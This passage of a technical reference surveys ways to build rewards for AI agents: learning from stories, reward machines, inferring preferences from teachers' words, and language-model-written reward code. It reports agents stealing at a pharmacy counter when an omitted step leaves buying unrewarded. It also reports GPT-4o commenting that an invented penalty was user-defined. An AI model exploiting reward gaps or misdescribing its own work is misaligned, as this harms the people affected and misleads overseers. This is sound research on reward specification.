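The actual plot graph had 13 events and produced 213 stories and a tree of 827 nodes. The agent trained for 200,000 episodes. The trained agent went to the clinic, then the bank, then the pharmacy, and took the strong drugs home. If the clinic's examination failed, it tried the doctor's office after the bank. If that failed too, it bought the weak drugs. The plot graph permitted all three routes.

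Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) presented Quixote as a system that trains robots to read stories. In this experiment, however, the researchers built the graph and matched its events to the grid by hand. The experiment showed that the reward works once somebody has written down the right events and orderings, but it didn't test real teachers' accounts.

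### When a step is missing

In *Learning from Stories*, a follow-up using the same 213 stories, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl removed one event at a time from the tree. The agent still behaved acceptably in most cases, but it stole when the missing event was withdrawing the money, buying the strong drugs or buying the weak drugs.

Buying takes two actions, asking for the item and then paying, while stealing takes one. If the purchase earns no reward, the agent loses 2 points by buying and only 1 by stealing. Rewarding the other steps in the story doesn't change this, because the agent can follow all of them and still steal at the counter.

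People often leave out steps that everyone knows, which is a serious problem for rewards based on what they say. Harrison and Riedl treat the share of stories that mention an event as a measure of its importance. But someone who says "I picked up my medicine" takes payment for granted. If few people mention paying, its weight could be too low to make up for the extra action, although paying matters a great deal.

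Harrison and colleagues also asked 83 people to compare recordings of different agents. In 74 of 108 comparisons, participants found the story-trained agent more humanlike than one that earned a reward only for bringing drugs home. They chose the other agent in 20 and called the two equal in 14.

The story-trained agent did less well against a scripted agent based on how three people had played. When the first examination succeeded, the two agents acted identically, and 21 of 33 responses correctly called them equal. When it failed, the scripted agent kept trying to get a prescription, while the story-trained agent went to the bank between attempts because this was more efficient. In that case, viewers preferred the scripted agent by 33 responses to 11, with 14 ties. The plot graph permitted both orders, but people apparently prefer to finish one errand before starting another.

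### Stories from crowd workers

In another 2016 paper, *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl used 60 stories that crowd workers wrote about a bank robbery. The workers described how they thought a robbery would happen, not something they had done. Harrison and Riedl gave them two characters, John the robber and Sally the teller, and required simple sentences with one verb and no pronouns.

Software grouped similar sentences into events and learned the possible orderings, which produced about 350,000 plots. It then compared the words in each event with the names of the 97 actions available in the simulated bank, and deleted events that matched no action closely enough. The matching threshold had a huge effect:

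| Similarity required | Plots left | Tree nodes | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | John repeatedly shows Sally the gun |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Close to the result with hand-made matches |
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | The police never appear |

The researchers had no general way of choosing the base reward, so they set it to 2 this time. Training took 500,000 episodes. Without stories, an agent rewarded for reaching any ending had the police arrest John before he took anything. With the stories, every policy was "consistent", meaning its events matched a plot in the training set.

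That is a weak test, because the training set contained only the events that the software could match. A robbery without police was consistent at 0.8 because the software had found no match for the police events. At 0.6, it matched events such as "John sees Sally" to showing the gun, so the agent behaved strangely in the bank while nominally following a permitted plot.

### Story Shaping

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Story Shaping*, needed only one story, and deliberately discarded its order. Their system converts the story into a knowledge graph, a set of facts with a subject, a relation and an object. For example, "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes ⟨You, DRINK, coffee⟩ and ⟨You, in, kitchen⟩. The agent builds a second graph of its own world as it plays. Its reward at each step is

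r′ = r + α(nρ) + βrₑ,

where r is the game's score, n is the number of new facts that match the story, ρ is the reward per match, and rₑ is a bonus for discovering new facts of any kind. The scaling factors α and β set how much each bonus counts.

The researchers tested this in three text games, in which the agent reads descriptions and types commands. In each game, they ran the trained agents 20 times. The last two columns show points for optional actions such as showering before work:

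| Game | Steps without story | Steps with story | Points without story | Points with story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going to work | 7.25 | 16.30 | 0.40 of 4 | 3.90 of 4 |
| Buying clothes | 6.30 | 12.35 | 0.90 of 4 | 3.70 of 4 |
| Getting medicine | 14.30 | 19.15 | 0.70 of 8 | 6.70 of 8 |

With or without the story, the agents won every time in the first two games and 95% of the time in the third. Unlike LEARN's shaping, this reward is meant to change the best policy, so the longer routes count as a success.

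Peng and colleagues call the points a measure of common sense, but they awarded them for actions mentioned in the story. In the story for the medicine game, the narrator drinks hot water and takes a shower, finds that neither helps, and then sees a doctor. The agent could get 4 of its 8 points for the water and the shower. Its average was 6.7, so it must usually have done at least one of them, which means it had learned to imitate the narrator's failed remedies. People who read the game transcripts did think the story-trained agents showed more common sense, though the difference was not significant for the medicine game.

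The method also worked with stories that ChatGPT wrote without knowing the games well. One story mentioned coffee, which wasn't in the game, but the agent still finished the game. The method works with stories about immoral behavior too. When the agent was given a story about a thug who kills a watchmaker, 73% of viewers correctly identified its behavior as the thug's.

Leaving order out of the reward is reasonable when the steps can only happen in one order, since nobody can drink coffee before finding some. But a nurse must wash their hands before changing a dressing, even though it is physically possible to wash them afterwards. Both orders make the same facts true, so a reward that ignores order would be the same for both.

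### Reward machines

A reward machine keeps track of order without listing every sequence. It is an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and it pays a reward when the agent completes a step. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. A simplified machine for the pharmacy could look like this:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
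| Nothing yet | Gets a prescription | Has prescription | 1 |
| Nothing yet | Withdraws money | Has money | 1 |
| Has prescription | Withdraws money | Has both | 1 |
| Has money | Gets a prescription | Has both | 1 |
| Has both | Buys the drugs | Finished | 1 |
| Any of these | Takes something without paying | Failed | 0 |

In the machine, the two orders lead to the same state, but a trajectory tree keeps them on separate branches. If six errands can be done in any order, a tree needs 1,957 nodes, while a machine needs only 64 states, one for each combination of finished errands. The machine can also end the attempt when the agent steals, whereas stealing only went unrewarded in Harrison and Riedl's tree.

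A reward machine based on one person's account can still be too strict. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, give the example of a bridge that can be built from wood and either iron or grass. If the machine requires wood first, an agent that starts next to the iron wastes time. They build a machine from every plan that reaches the goal, and prove that its best policies earn at least as much reward as those from a machine based on any single plan. Their agents also earned more reward in three tasks in a Minecraft-like grid.

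However, their plans come from a hand-written list of what each action requires and achieves, not from people's accounts. If that list included theft, the machine would permit it. People's stories are useful partly because they leave out methods that work but aren't acceptable.

Other researchers have turned narrated demonstrations of team play into programs, and language models can now write reward machines. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a written description of the task and a picture of the environment. GPT-4o produced the reward machine, code to detect each event, and a short instruction for each state. A second model criticised the result, and a person could correct it.

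In a Minecraft-like world, the agent had to gather wood, stone and iron before mining a diamond. An agent rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress, while one with the generated reward machine consistently finished. The policy also received the current instruction as input, which let it complete a new combination of familiar steps without more training. But the detection code needs the simulator's internal data, which a robot with a camera doesn't have.

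### RM-VLM

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) replaces that code with a vision-language model. A language model first lists the conditions that matter, such as "the drawer is open", and writes a reward machine that uses them. The vision-language model then judges which conditions hold in each image. The reward machine keeps track of what happened earlier, so the vision-language model doesn't have to.

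A single wrong judgement could move the machine to the wrong state, so RM-VLM keeps a probability for each state. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to reach a red object on a grid of 64 cells, six of which contain objects, each with a colour and a shape. We assume that the vision model reports a condition 90% of the time when it holds and 5% of the time when it doesn't.

If the model outputs "red" but no shape, the output is probably wrong. The probability that the cell is empty and the model makes this error is about 0.037, compared with 0.002 that the cell holds a red object whose shape the model missed. The probability that the agent has finished therefore rises only to 0.06. If the model outputs both "red" and "circle", that probability rises to 0.84. The agent's reward is the change in the expected total it has earned, so if finishing is worth 1, the reward is 0.06 in the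 first case and 0.84 in the second.

The researchers tested 12 tasks in a grid world, a simulated robot scene and a 3D room, using policies trained on recorded behaviour. The table compares RM-VLM with the best of three methods that had no reward machine: imitating the recordings, scoring progress with GVL, and asking a vision model whether the whole task was complete.

| Task | Best success without a machine | RM-VLM |
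|---|---|---|
| Grid: red triangle, then green, then blue | 31% | 100% |
| Grid: all six objects, red before blue before green | 0% | 98% |
| Robot: open the drawer and the window | 73% | 98% |
| Robot: close both, then lock them | 10% | 53% |
| Robot: cube in the drawer, window open | 2% | 73% |
| Room: red box, then green, then blue | 21% | 74% |
| Room: three balls in order, never a box | 18% | 56% |

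RM-VLM did better on all 12 tasks, partly because of memory. On "reach a triangle, then a circle", GVL's scores correlated only 0.54 with the true order of the images, because an image of the agent between two shapes doesn't show whether it has already visited the triangle. Scoring the two steps separately raised the correlation to 0.99.

The state probabilities compensated for some very poor judgements. The vision model correctly judged whether the window was open only 59% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been correct 64% of the time. The robot still opened both the drawer and the window in 98% of attempts, as often as with perfect judgements. Trusting every judgement reduced this to 59%, although that version also lacked extra machine states for unlocking the drawer and window. The robot closed and locked both in only 53% of attempts, compared with 97% with perfect judgements.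 A different training algorithm reached 92% using the same vision model's judgements, so the judgements were not the only problem.

All of these policies used machines written by experts. In a separate test, the language model wrote its own conditions and machines, and 114 of 120 were equivalent to the experts' versions. The whole process would therefore probably work, but the researchers didn't train policies with the generated machines. The method also needs some correctly labelled recordings to estimate how often the vision model is wrong, and its machines can't handle tasks that require open-ended counting.

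Each task came from a single written command, so RM-VLM didn't have to reconcile several people's accounts. Some commands left out steps. For example, "Open both the drawer and the window" leaves out unlocking them, but the researchers gave the language model a separate description of the environment's physical rules. For the pharmacy, someone would also have to tell the language model that customers pay, or rely on it to know.

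## Inferring what the teacher values from words and behaviour

A reward machine can record whether the agent paid for the drugs, but many preferences are a matter of degree, such as how far the agent should detour to keep a mug away from a laptop. One approach is to write the reward as a weighted sum of features and treat the teacher's words as evidence about the weights.

### From a comment to a set of weights

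In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) wanted a learner to use whatever people chose to say about its attempts. They reduced each comment to a sentiment (a number for how positive it is) and target features (the features it is about).

They tested this in a game in which the learner steers a robot around a field of coloured shapes and collects some of them. Each kind of object, such as a pink square, is a feature, and its weight is what the object is worth. The teacher can see these values but the learner can't. The target features depend on the form of the comment:

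| Form | Example | Target features | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | Whatever the learner just collected | +17 |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | The objects in that corner | +17 |
| Descriptive | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | Light-blue squares | +13 |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | Yellow objects | −16 |

The researchers used an existing program for analysing social media posts to score each message's sentiment from −1 to 1, then multiplied the score by 30. A classifier trained on 685 labelled messages identified each message's form, and word lists matched terms such as "magenta" to the colours in the game.

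The learner then assumes that

sentiment = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + noise,

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the unknown weights, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the shares of the comment that concern each feature, which add up to 1. It estimates the weights by Bayesian linear regression, which starts with a range of plausible values for each weight and narrows the range with every comment. At first each weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 25. This puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10, the range of values in the game. The noise has a variance of 0.5.

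Take the comment about light-blue squares. All of it concerns one feature, so f is 1 for that feature and 0 for the rest. The new mean is

25 / (25 + 0.5) × 13 ≈ 12.7.

The variance falls from 25 to about 0.5, so the learner is now almost certain about light-blue squares, but it has learned nothing about any other object.

Now suppose the learner collects three pink squares and two pink triangles, and the teacher praises it with a sentiment of 17. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4. The learner's uncertainty about the sentiment, including the noise, is 25 × (0.6² + 0.4²) + 0.5 = 13.5, and the new means are

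25 × 0.6 / 13.5 × 17 ≈ 18.9 for pink squares, and
25 × 0.4 / 13.5 × 17 ≈ 12.6 for pink triangles.

The praise fixes only the weighted average of the square and triangle values, at about 17, so the learner divides the credit between them according to how many of each it collected. Values of 30 for squares and −2.5 for triangles would fit the praise just as well, and would make triangles worth avoiding. The learner therefore stays much less certain, with standard deviations of 2.9 for squares and 4.2 for triangles, compared with 0.7 for the light-blue squares after the description.

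No object in the game was worth more than 10, so all these estimates are too high. This does little harm, because the learner only uses them to decide which objects to collect.

### Tests with human teachers

Sumers and colleagues first recruited 104 pairs of people, with one person in each pair teaching and the other learning. Each pair played ten levels. In each level, the learner had eight seconds to collect objects, only enough time to reach one corner of the field. The teacher could then send as many messages as they liked.

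Teachers praised or criticised in 63% of episodes, described objects in 34%, and said what the learner should have done in 6%. They mostly began with descriptions and switched to praise as the learner improved. The descriptions are the most relevant to narrated demonstrations, because the learner has not yet made an attempt for the teacher to praise.

The researchers then recruited 148 more people to teach three artificial learners. The "literal" learner worked as described above. The "pragmatic" learner also drew conclusions from what teachers left out. The third was a small neural network trained on messages from the human pairs to predict the value of each kind of object. The table gives each learner's average score as a percentage of the best possible score. In the replayed condition, the learner received old messages from the human pairs, so its behaviour had no effect on the messages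 it received.

| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner came close to the human learners, even though the humans could see their score after each level and the artificial learners couldn't. Across both conditions, it scored an estimated 7.8 points higher than the literal learner (95% confidence interval: 2.7 to 12.9). The neural network and the literal learner did not differ significantly.

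The live teachers' advantage over replayed messages grew as the levels went on, presumably because they could respond to the learner's mistakes, which a recorded narration can't do.

### What teachers leave out

The pragmatic learner differed from the literal one in two ways. When a comment such as "pink circles" had no clear sentiment, the pragmatic learner assumed a positive sentiment of 15, since people seldom name objects that don't matter. After each update, it made another update, with a sentiment of −30, for every feature the comment did not concern.

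Without the second rule, the literal learner learns nothing about yellow circles from a comment about light-blue squares. It acts on a random guess drawn from its beliefs, so it will pick up yellow circles next to the squares about half the time. The pragmatic learner will usually leave them alone. In a test using only descriptive comments, drawn at random from many teachers, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 and the literal one 40.6. Sumers and colleagues did not test the two changes separately, so the default positive sentiment may account for some of the gain.

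The rule treats unmentioned features as bad, although it is often described as assuming they don't matter. A feature that starts at 0 becomes negative after an update of −30. That is reasonable when the learner is choosing what to pick up and the teacher names the best objects. It would be a mistake in the mug example, because a robot told about the laptop would start avoiding the wall. The rule also fails when the teacher gives a warning. "I think yellow is bad" probably means the other colours are better, but the rule lowers their values too.

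In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) draw a more cautious inference from what people leave out. They showed people two mushrooms and asked which was better and which features had decided it. If someone prefers a light, green mushroom to a heavy, red one and mentions only the colour, the learner assumes that this person would also prefer a heavy, green mushroom to a light, red one, and adds this comparison to its training data. The mushrooms had six features, so an answer that mentions one of them produces up to 31 extra comparisons. These teach the learner that the unmentioned features made no difference to the choice, not that they are good or bad.

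This version of the assumption can be broad or narrow. If someone doesn't mention weight, the learner could conclude that weight never matters, or only that these two mushrooms differ too little in weight for it to matter. Peng, Sun and colleagues chose the narrower version because it is more cautious. The same caution makes sense for robots, because a teacher comparing two routes that both avoid a vase has no reason to mention the vase, but would care if a third route knocked it over.

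In simulations, the method learned the true reward from fewer examples than ordinary comparisons did. Its advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered, which makes sense because a person who cares about one feature leaves the other five unmentioned. A study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, gave similar results. Participants who named the important features did not take significantly longer or feel significantly more frustrated than those who only chose a mushroom, though a study with groups of 12 could easily miss a modest difference.

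Even the narrow assumption can be too strong. In an example from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* by Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), a customer says, "I'd like the JetBlue flight," and that flight is expensive. A learner that considers only the choice might conclude that the customer likes expensive flights. The wording suggests that the customer chose the flight for its airline, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to price. They may prefer cheap flights but have decided that JetBlue was worth the extra money this time.

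Lin and colleagues therefore treat a request as a mixture of two things. With probability α, the speaker picks words that will get them the right flight now, and with probability 1 − α they pick words that describe their general preferences:

p(words | preferences, options) = α × p(words that identify the best option) + (1 − α) × p(words that describe the preferences).

The learner infers which preferences would make someone likely to say what they said, and stays uncertain about how much the person cares about price until it has seen more requests. Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages from people who played a flight-booking game with assigned preferences. Their model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that used the messages only to pick a flight.

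In all these experiments, the researchers told the teachers what to value, usually by listing what each feature was worth. The teachers therefore knew exactly what mattered and only had to decide what to say. Real teachers overlook some things and take others for granted, so their silence about a feature is weaker evidence of what they value.

A robot could also ask about the teacher's preferences instead of assuming them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that identifies the features its demonstrations have left unclear, states in words the preferences it has inferred, and requests new demonstrations to correct any mistakes. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) studies which questions would clarify such features. Both methods need an initial list of candidate features, so they can't ask about features missing from it.

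### When to describe and when to instruct

A teacher can say "take that one" or explain what makes it good. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) worked out which is more useful to an agent that must make further choices alone. In their paper, a description gives the value of a feature, such as "green mushrooms are worth 2". The descriptions in Tung and colleagues' videos are broader and are mostly about where an object is going.

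In one game, a guide advises a tourist who will pick one mushroom from each of several patches. A green mushroom is worth 2, a red one 0 and a blue one −2. Spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Each patch contains three of the nine possible mushrooms, and the guide can see only the first patch.

A tourist who follows an instruction literally takes the named mushroom whenever it is there and otherwise picks at random. A tourist who hears a description uses that feature's value and counts every other feature as 0, the average of its possible values. The value of an utterance over H patches is

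U = (1/H) × (reward in the first patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (average reward in a later patch).

Suppose the first patch contains a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid blue one (−2) and a striped blue one (−3). The formula gives these values for three things the guide could say:

| Utterance | 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches | 10 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
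| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.98 | **0.97** | **0.97** | 0.96 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −1.33 | −0.03 | 0.62 | **1.02** |

The instruction is best if the tourist visits only this patch, but it is much less useful later because two thirds of patches don't contain a spotted red mushroom. The warning about blue works in this patch and most others. The advice about green is useless in this patch, which has no green mushrooms, but it is the most useful over ten patches.

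Instructions have a bigger advantage when there are more mushrooms to choose from, because an instruction always identifies one mushroom, while several mushrooms in a large patch may share a feature.

To find out whether people choose their words this way, the researchers asked participants to advise 28 tourists each. Some were visiting only the visible patch, and others were going on to one or three more. Participants chose an instruction or a description from menus. Excluding people who failed comprehension or attention checks left 99 participants and 2,772 pieces of advice. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the others, and nearly everyone used both.

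The choice between the two is itself informative. An instruction suggests that the guide is thinking about this patch, so the agent shouldn't read too much into it. A description suggests that the guide has later patches in mind. The researchers built an agent that considers every combination of feature values and number of patches, and asks how likely a helpful guide would be to say these words in each case. They compared it with agents that made simpler assumptions:

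| How the agent interprets the advice | Average reward in a later patch |
|---|---|
| Literally | 0.79 |
| As meant for 1 patch | 0.83 |
| As meant for 4 patches | 0.91 |
| As meant for the true number of patches | 0.93 |
| Inferring the number of patches | 0.94 |

Picking at random would earn 0 on average, and perfect choices would earn 1.75. The agents' rewards all come from a single piece of advice. The advice still helped when the agents went on to learn from experience. Over 25 picks, an agent without advice earned 12.14 points less than perfect choices would have, compared with 10.23 less for the literal agent and 9.55 less for the one that inferred the number of patches.

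Treating advice as general is risky when the speaker didn't mean it that way. In Sumers and colleagues' simulations for *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), guides considered only the first patch, but the agent assumed they were thinking further ahead. It generalised too broadly and did worse than an agent that took the advice literally.

Looking beyond the literal meaning of the teacher's words helped only with instructions. It raised the average reward by 0.42, because an agent told to take the spotted red mushroom could work out which feature values would make it the best of the three mushrooms. A literal agent learns nothing from that instruction about patches that have no spotted red mushroom. With descriptions, the agent that looked beyond the literal meaning did slightly worse than the literal one, by 0.07.

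Sumers and colleagues trace the loss to their model's wrong assumption about honesty. The model assumes that a guide cares only about the tourist's reward and will exaggerate if that helps, for instance by saying that spots are worth 2 to make the tourist more likely to choose them. An agent that expects exaggeration gives less weight to stated values, but the participants almost always told the truth.

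This seems to contradict the earlier game with coloured shapes, where the pragmatic learner's biggest gain came from descriptions. The results probably differ because the literal learner in the shapes game guessed at the value of features the teacher hadn't mentioned, while the one in the mushroom game already counted them as zero. Once a learner ignores unmentioned features, it may have little more to infer from a clear and truthful description.

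By this analysis, sentences about what matters are more useful in narrated demonstrations than sentences about the next move, because the agent will have to work without the teacher. For example, "I am keeping it away from the laptop" should help in more rooms than "now I go left". However, each choice in the mushroom game takes a single step, and participants picked from a menu of statements that the agent already understood. A teacher in a kitchen would have to identify the right feature and then put it into words.

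### Combining a demonstration with a sentence

The studies so far rely mainly on words. Masked IRL, by Hwang and colleagues, combines words with demonstrations. The teacher's sentence determines which parts of the situation matter, and the demonstration shows what to do about them.

The task is to carry a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A list of 19 numbers describes each moment: 12 for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. GPT-4o reads the instruction and produces a mask, which marks each number 1 if it is relevant and 0 if it isn't. For "Stay away from the laptop", the mask should mark the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant and everything else as irrelevant.

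A neural network then learns a reward r from the demonstrations and the masks together. Training reduces the sum

−log p(demonstration | sentence) + λ Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|.

The left-hand term is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which adjusts the reward so that the demonstrated paths become likely. The right-hand term is the masking loss. The system takes a state s from the demonstration, adds random noise to one number at a time, and checks whether the reward changes. A change adds to the loss only if the mask mⱼ for that number is 0. λ sets the weight of the masking loss, and was 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

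Suppose the instruction is about the laptop, and moving the person slightly raises the reward from 1.0 to 1.2. The person's position has a mask of 0, so this adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the loss, and training will make the reward depend less on where the person is. If moving the laptop causes the same change, there is no penalty.

With the masking loss, the network can still learn to avoid the laptop even if GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, as long as the evidence from the demonstrations outweighs the penalty. A simpler design, which replaces every number marked irrelevant with zero before it reaches the network, would make this impossible.

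The masking loss is another way of assuming that unmentioned features don't matter, and it would not solve the problem of the mug and the wall from the beginning of this reference. If the wall never moves, the robot can tell how close it is to the wall from the gripper's position alone, and almost every instruction makes that position relevant. The network could therefore learn a reward that depends on distance to the wall without penalty. The method works best for things with their own entry in the list, such as the laptop and the person.

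### How well masking worked

Hwang and colleagues gave simulated people preferences about five features: the mug's tilt and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. A simulated person could prefer more of a feature, prefer less of it or be neutral, which allows 3⁵ − 1 = 242 combinations, excluding the one that is neutral about every feature. The networks first trained on 40 of these combinations and then trained briefly on 30 new ones, with up to ten demonstrations for each.

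The main measure was the win rate, or how often the learned reward scores the better of two paths higher. One baseline zeroed out the irrelevant numbers. The other, based on Fu and colleagues' method, received the sentence as an input but no mask. Masked IRL's win rate was up to 15% higher than the baseline without masks, which needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do equally well.

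Zeroing out the irrelevant numbers worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from GPT-4o, especially when there were more demonstrations to learn from. Masked IRL worked well with both. Handling imperfect masks matters in practice because only someone who already knows the true reward can provide perfect ones.

In the test on a real robot arm, two experts guided it by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers used each learned reward to pick the best path from a set of recorded ones, and measured how much worse it was than the truly best path in the set. This shortfall was 44.8% smaller with GPT-4o's masks than for the baseline without masks, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks. The researchers didn't train any agent by reinforcement learning, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a robot searched freely for ways to earn a high reward.

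### Completing vague sentences

People often leave out part of what they mean because the situation makes it clear. Hwang and colleagues tested instructions that omit the object, such as "Stay close", and instructions that omit whether to approach or avoid the object, such as "Table".

To complete such a sentence, their system gives GPT-5 the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and prompts it to explain why the person didn't take the shortest one. Suppose both paths pass 50 centimetres from the person, but the shortest path passes 10 centimetres from the laptop and the demonstrated path passes 35. "Stay away" then most likely refers to the laptop. If the detour increased both distances, GPT-5 can return two completed sentences, and the system trains on both.

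The correct sentence was among GPT-5's answers 76.4% of the time. It gave 1.12 answers on average, so it was usually committing to a single interpretation. The completed sentences also led to better masks:

| Sentence used to make the mask | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Completed by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
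| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

When a sentence was vague, GPT-4o marked too much as relevant. Completing the sentence removed many of the extra marks, but when GPT-5 chose the wrong object, the mask could omit the right one. Such omissions probably explain the slight fall from 91% to 88%.

Masked IRL with completed sentences had a 21.4% higher win rate on new preferences than the unmasked baseline that learned from vague sentences. This gain comes from both masking and completing the sentences. Completing the sentences helped all three methods.

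The test was fairly easy because only one feature mattered at a time, there were three objects to choose from, and the researchers explained in the prompt how to interpret some typical paths. For example, they told GPT-5 that if the arm passes high above the table and over the laptop, "stay away" refers to the table. The method also can't identify a reason that isn't in the list of 19 numbers. If the teacher went round a loose cable, GPT-5 would have to attribute the detour to the table, the laptop or the person.

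*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) divides the work in a similar way, with demonstrations determining the weights, but the person's spoken corrections revise the set of features. A teacher could in principle add the cable as a feature.

### Words that accompany a correction

A person can also speak while physically correcting the robot. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the speech and the correction in a Bayesian update like the one for the coloured shapes. A driver might turn the wheel of a semi-autonomous car and say, "Stay away from the cones!" The turn also moves the car out of its lane and nearer to a puddle, so the turn alone could mean several things.

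A language model reads the sentence along with a summary of how the correction changed each feature. It marks which features the sentence concerns, suggests how much each weight should change, and states how confident it is. For each feature, the weight then changes by

(σ²Δ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1),

where Δ is how much the correction changed the feature, μ is the change the language model suggests, σ² is large when the language model is unsure, and Λ is large for features the sentence doesn't concern, which keeps their weights nearly fixed.

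In an example with Λ = 1, the driver steers away from a cone, so Δ = 0.5 for the weight on distance from the cone, and the language model suggests μ = 1. If the suggestion has low uncertainty (σ² = 0.1), the weight rises by 0.95, close to the suggested value. If the uncertainty is high (σ² = 10), the weight rises by 0.55, close to what the steering alone would give. If the driver says "stay away" but turns towards the cone by mistake, Δ = −0.5. The weight still rises by 0.86 when the uncertainty is low. When it is high, the weight falls by 0.36 and the car learns to approach cones.

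One participant in the study did make this mistake, and the update prevented the wrong change. Another said "coin" instead of "cone". The language model interpreted this correctly because there was a cone on the road and no coin.

In simulation, words alone worked about as well as words and steering together. In the hardest driving scene, the error in the learned weights was 0.202 with words alone and 0.206 with both. The language model still received the summary of the correction in the words-only version. The simulated drivers' sentences referred fairly directly to the robot's features, as in "Steer clear of the cone."

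With 15 non-experts, however, the combined method had a significantly lower error than either words alone (p = 0.015) or steering alone (p = 0.040). They often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. Experiments with tidy, simulated sentences may therefore overstate how much a system can learn from words alone.

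## Language models that turn a description into a reward

QuickLAP's language model could only adjust the weights of features that someone had already listed. A language model can also choose the features and write the whole reward function as code. It starts from a request, such as "push the box to the target", and fills in any details the person left out.

### From a sentence to a few lines of code

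*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a typical set of inputs: a description of the task, the parts of the simulator's code that name its measurable quantities, a list of possible actions, the person's wishes about how the agent should behave, and rules for writing the code. Software then checks that the reward function the model writes runs and uses only quantities that exist. The simulator runs the checked function at every step, and training works as it would with a hand-written reward.

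*The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this approach from using a model to score behaviour directly, as D&A does. Code is much faster to run. According to *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026), one request to a large model takes 1 to 10 seconds, while simple reward code takes microseconds. Training a single policy can take 50 million steps, and a model that scored them one after another, at one second each, would take 19 months.

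In one of Qian and colleagues' simulations, a robot moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink. One of the wishes was that it should avoid a stool on its way to pick up or put down an egg. In simplified form, GPT-4o wrote:

```python
reward = 0
gap = distance(robot, stool)
if subtask in [PICK_UP_EGG, PUT_DOWN_EGG]:
    if gap < 1.5:        # INVENTED: how close is too close
        reward = -2.0    # INVENTED: how bad that is
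```

The line about eggs comes from the sentence, but the model chose both marked numbers and the shape of the penalty. The robot loses 2 points per step whether it passes 1.4 units from the stool or brushes against it, so moving farther from the stool within the circle doesn't reduce the penalty.

Such numbers can change what the agent does. In another simulation, a rescue robot delivers supplies across a grid and should avoid danger zones while carrying them. GPT-4o's code took away 5 points for each step in a danger zone, and a comment in the code called this a penalty defined by the user, although no user had defined it. When the researchers put the same wish in a different prompt, the model's code took away 1 point.

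The prompt stated that the robot loses 1 point for each step. On a grid, a detour always adds an even number of steps. If training also deducts that point, a penalty of 5 makes a detour around one dangerous square worthwhile when it adds two or four steps, but not six. With a penalty of 1, the robot would walk straight through unless a safe route was equally short, which is less caution than most people would expect when they ask a robot to avoid danger.

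Su and colleagues warn that one model may write substantially different rewards for the same sentence if the rest of the prompt changes. Their example is "agents should cooperate", which could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping. They wrote a position paper and didn't test how often this happens, but the two danger-zone penalties show that it can.

### The systems of 2023

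Three systems established the method in 2023. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023) used one language model to fill in a template describing the desired motion, and another to turn this into code that set the parameters of reward terms people had written in advance. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) let the model write the terms itself, so it could handle objects such as chairs that a single point can't represent. The generated rewards worked about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Text2Reward also revised the code after a person commented on a video of the trained agent. For example, the instruction "lie down" left it unclear which way up a four-legged robot should be, and one comment settled it. The researchers wrote these comments themselves. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the revisions. GPT-4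 read the simulator's code and wrote 16 reward functions at a time. It then received the best one, with a record of how each term's value had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. Over five separate runs of five rounds each, it wrote up to 400 reward functions per task. The final rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks.

Eureka chose the best reward in each round using a measure of success that people had already coded. On 20 of the tasks, this measure was whether the agent had succeeded. Eureka was therefore mostly solving reward shaping, since the goal didn't have to come from the description. Its training record contained only numbers, which may look the same for a robot that pushes a box to the target and one that throws it there. The systems from 2026 pay more attention to how the agent does the task.

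### Separate rewards for what to do and how to do it

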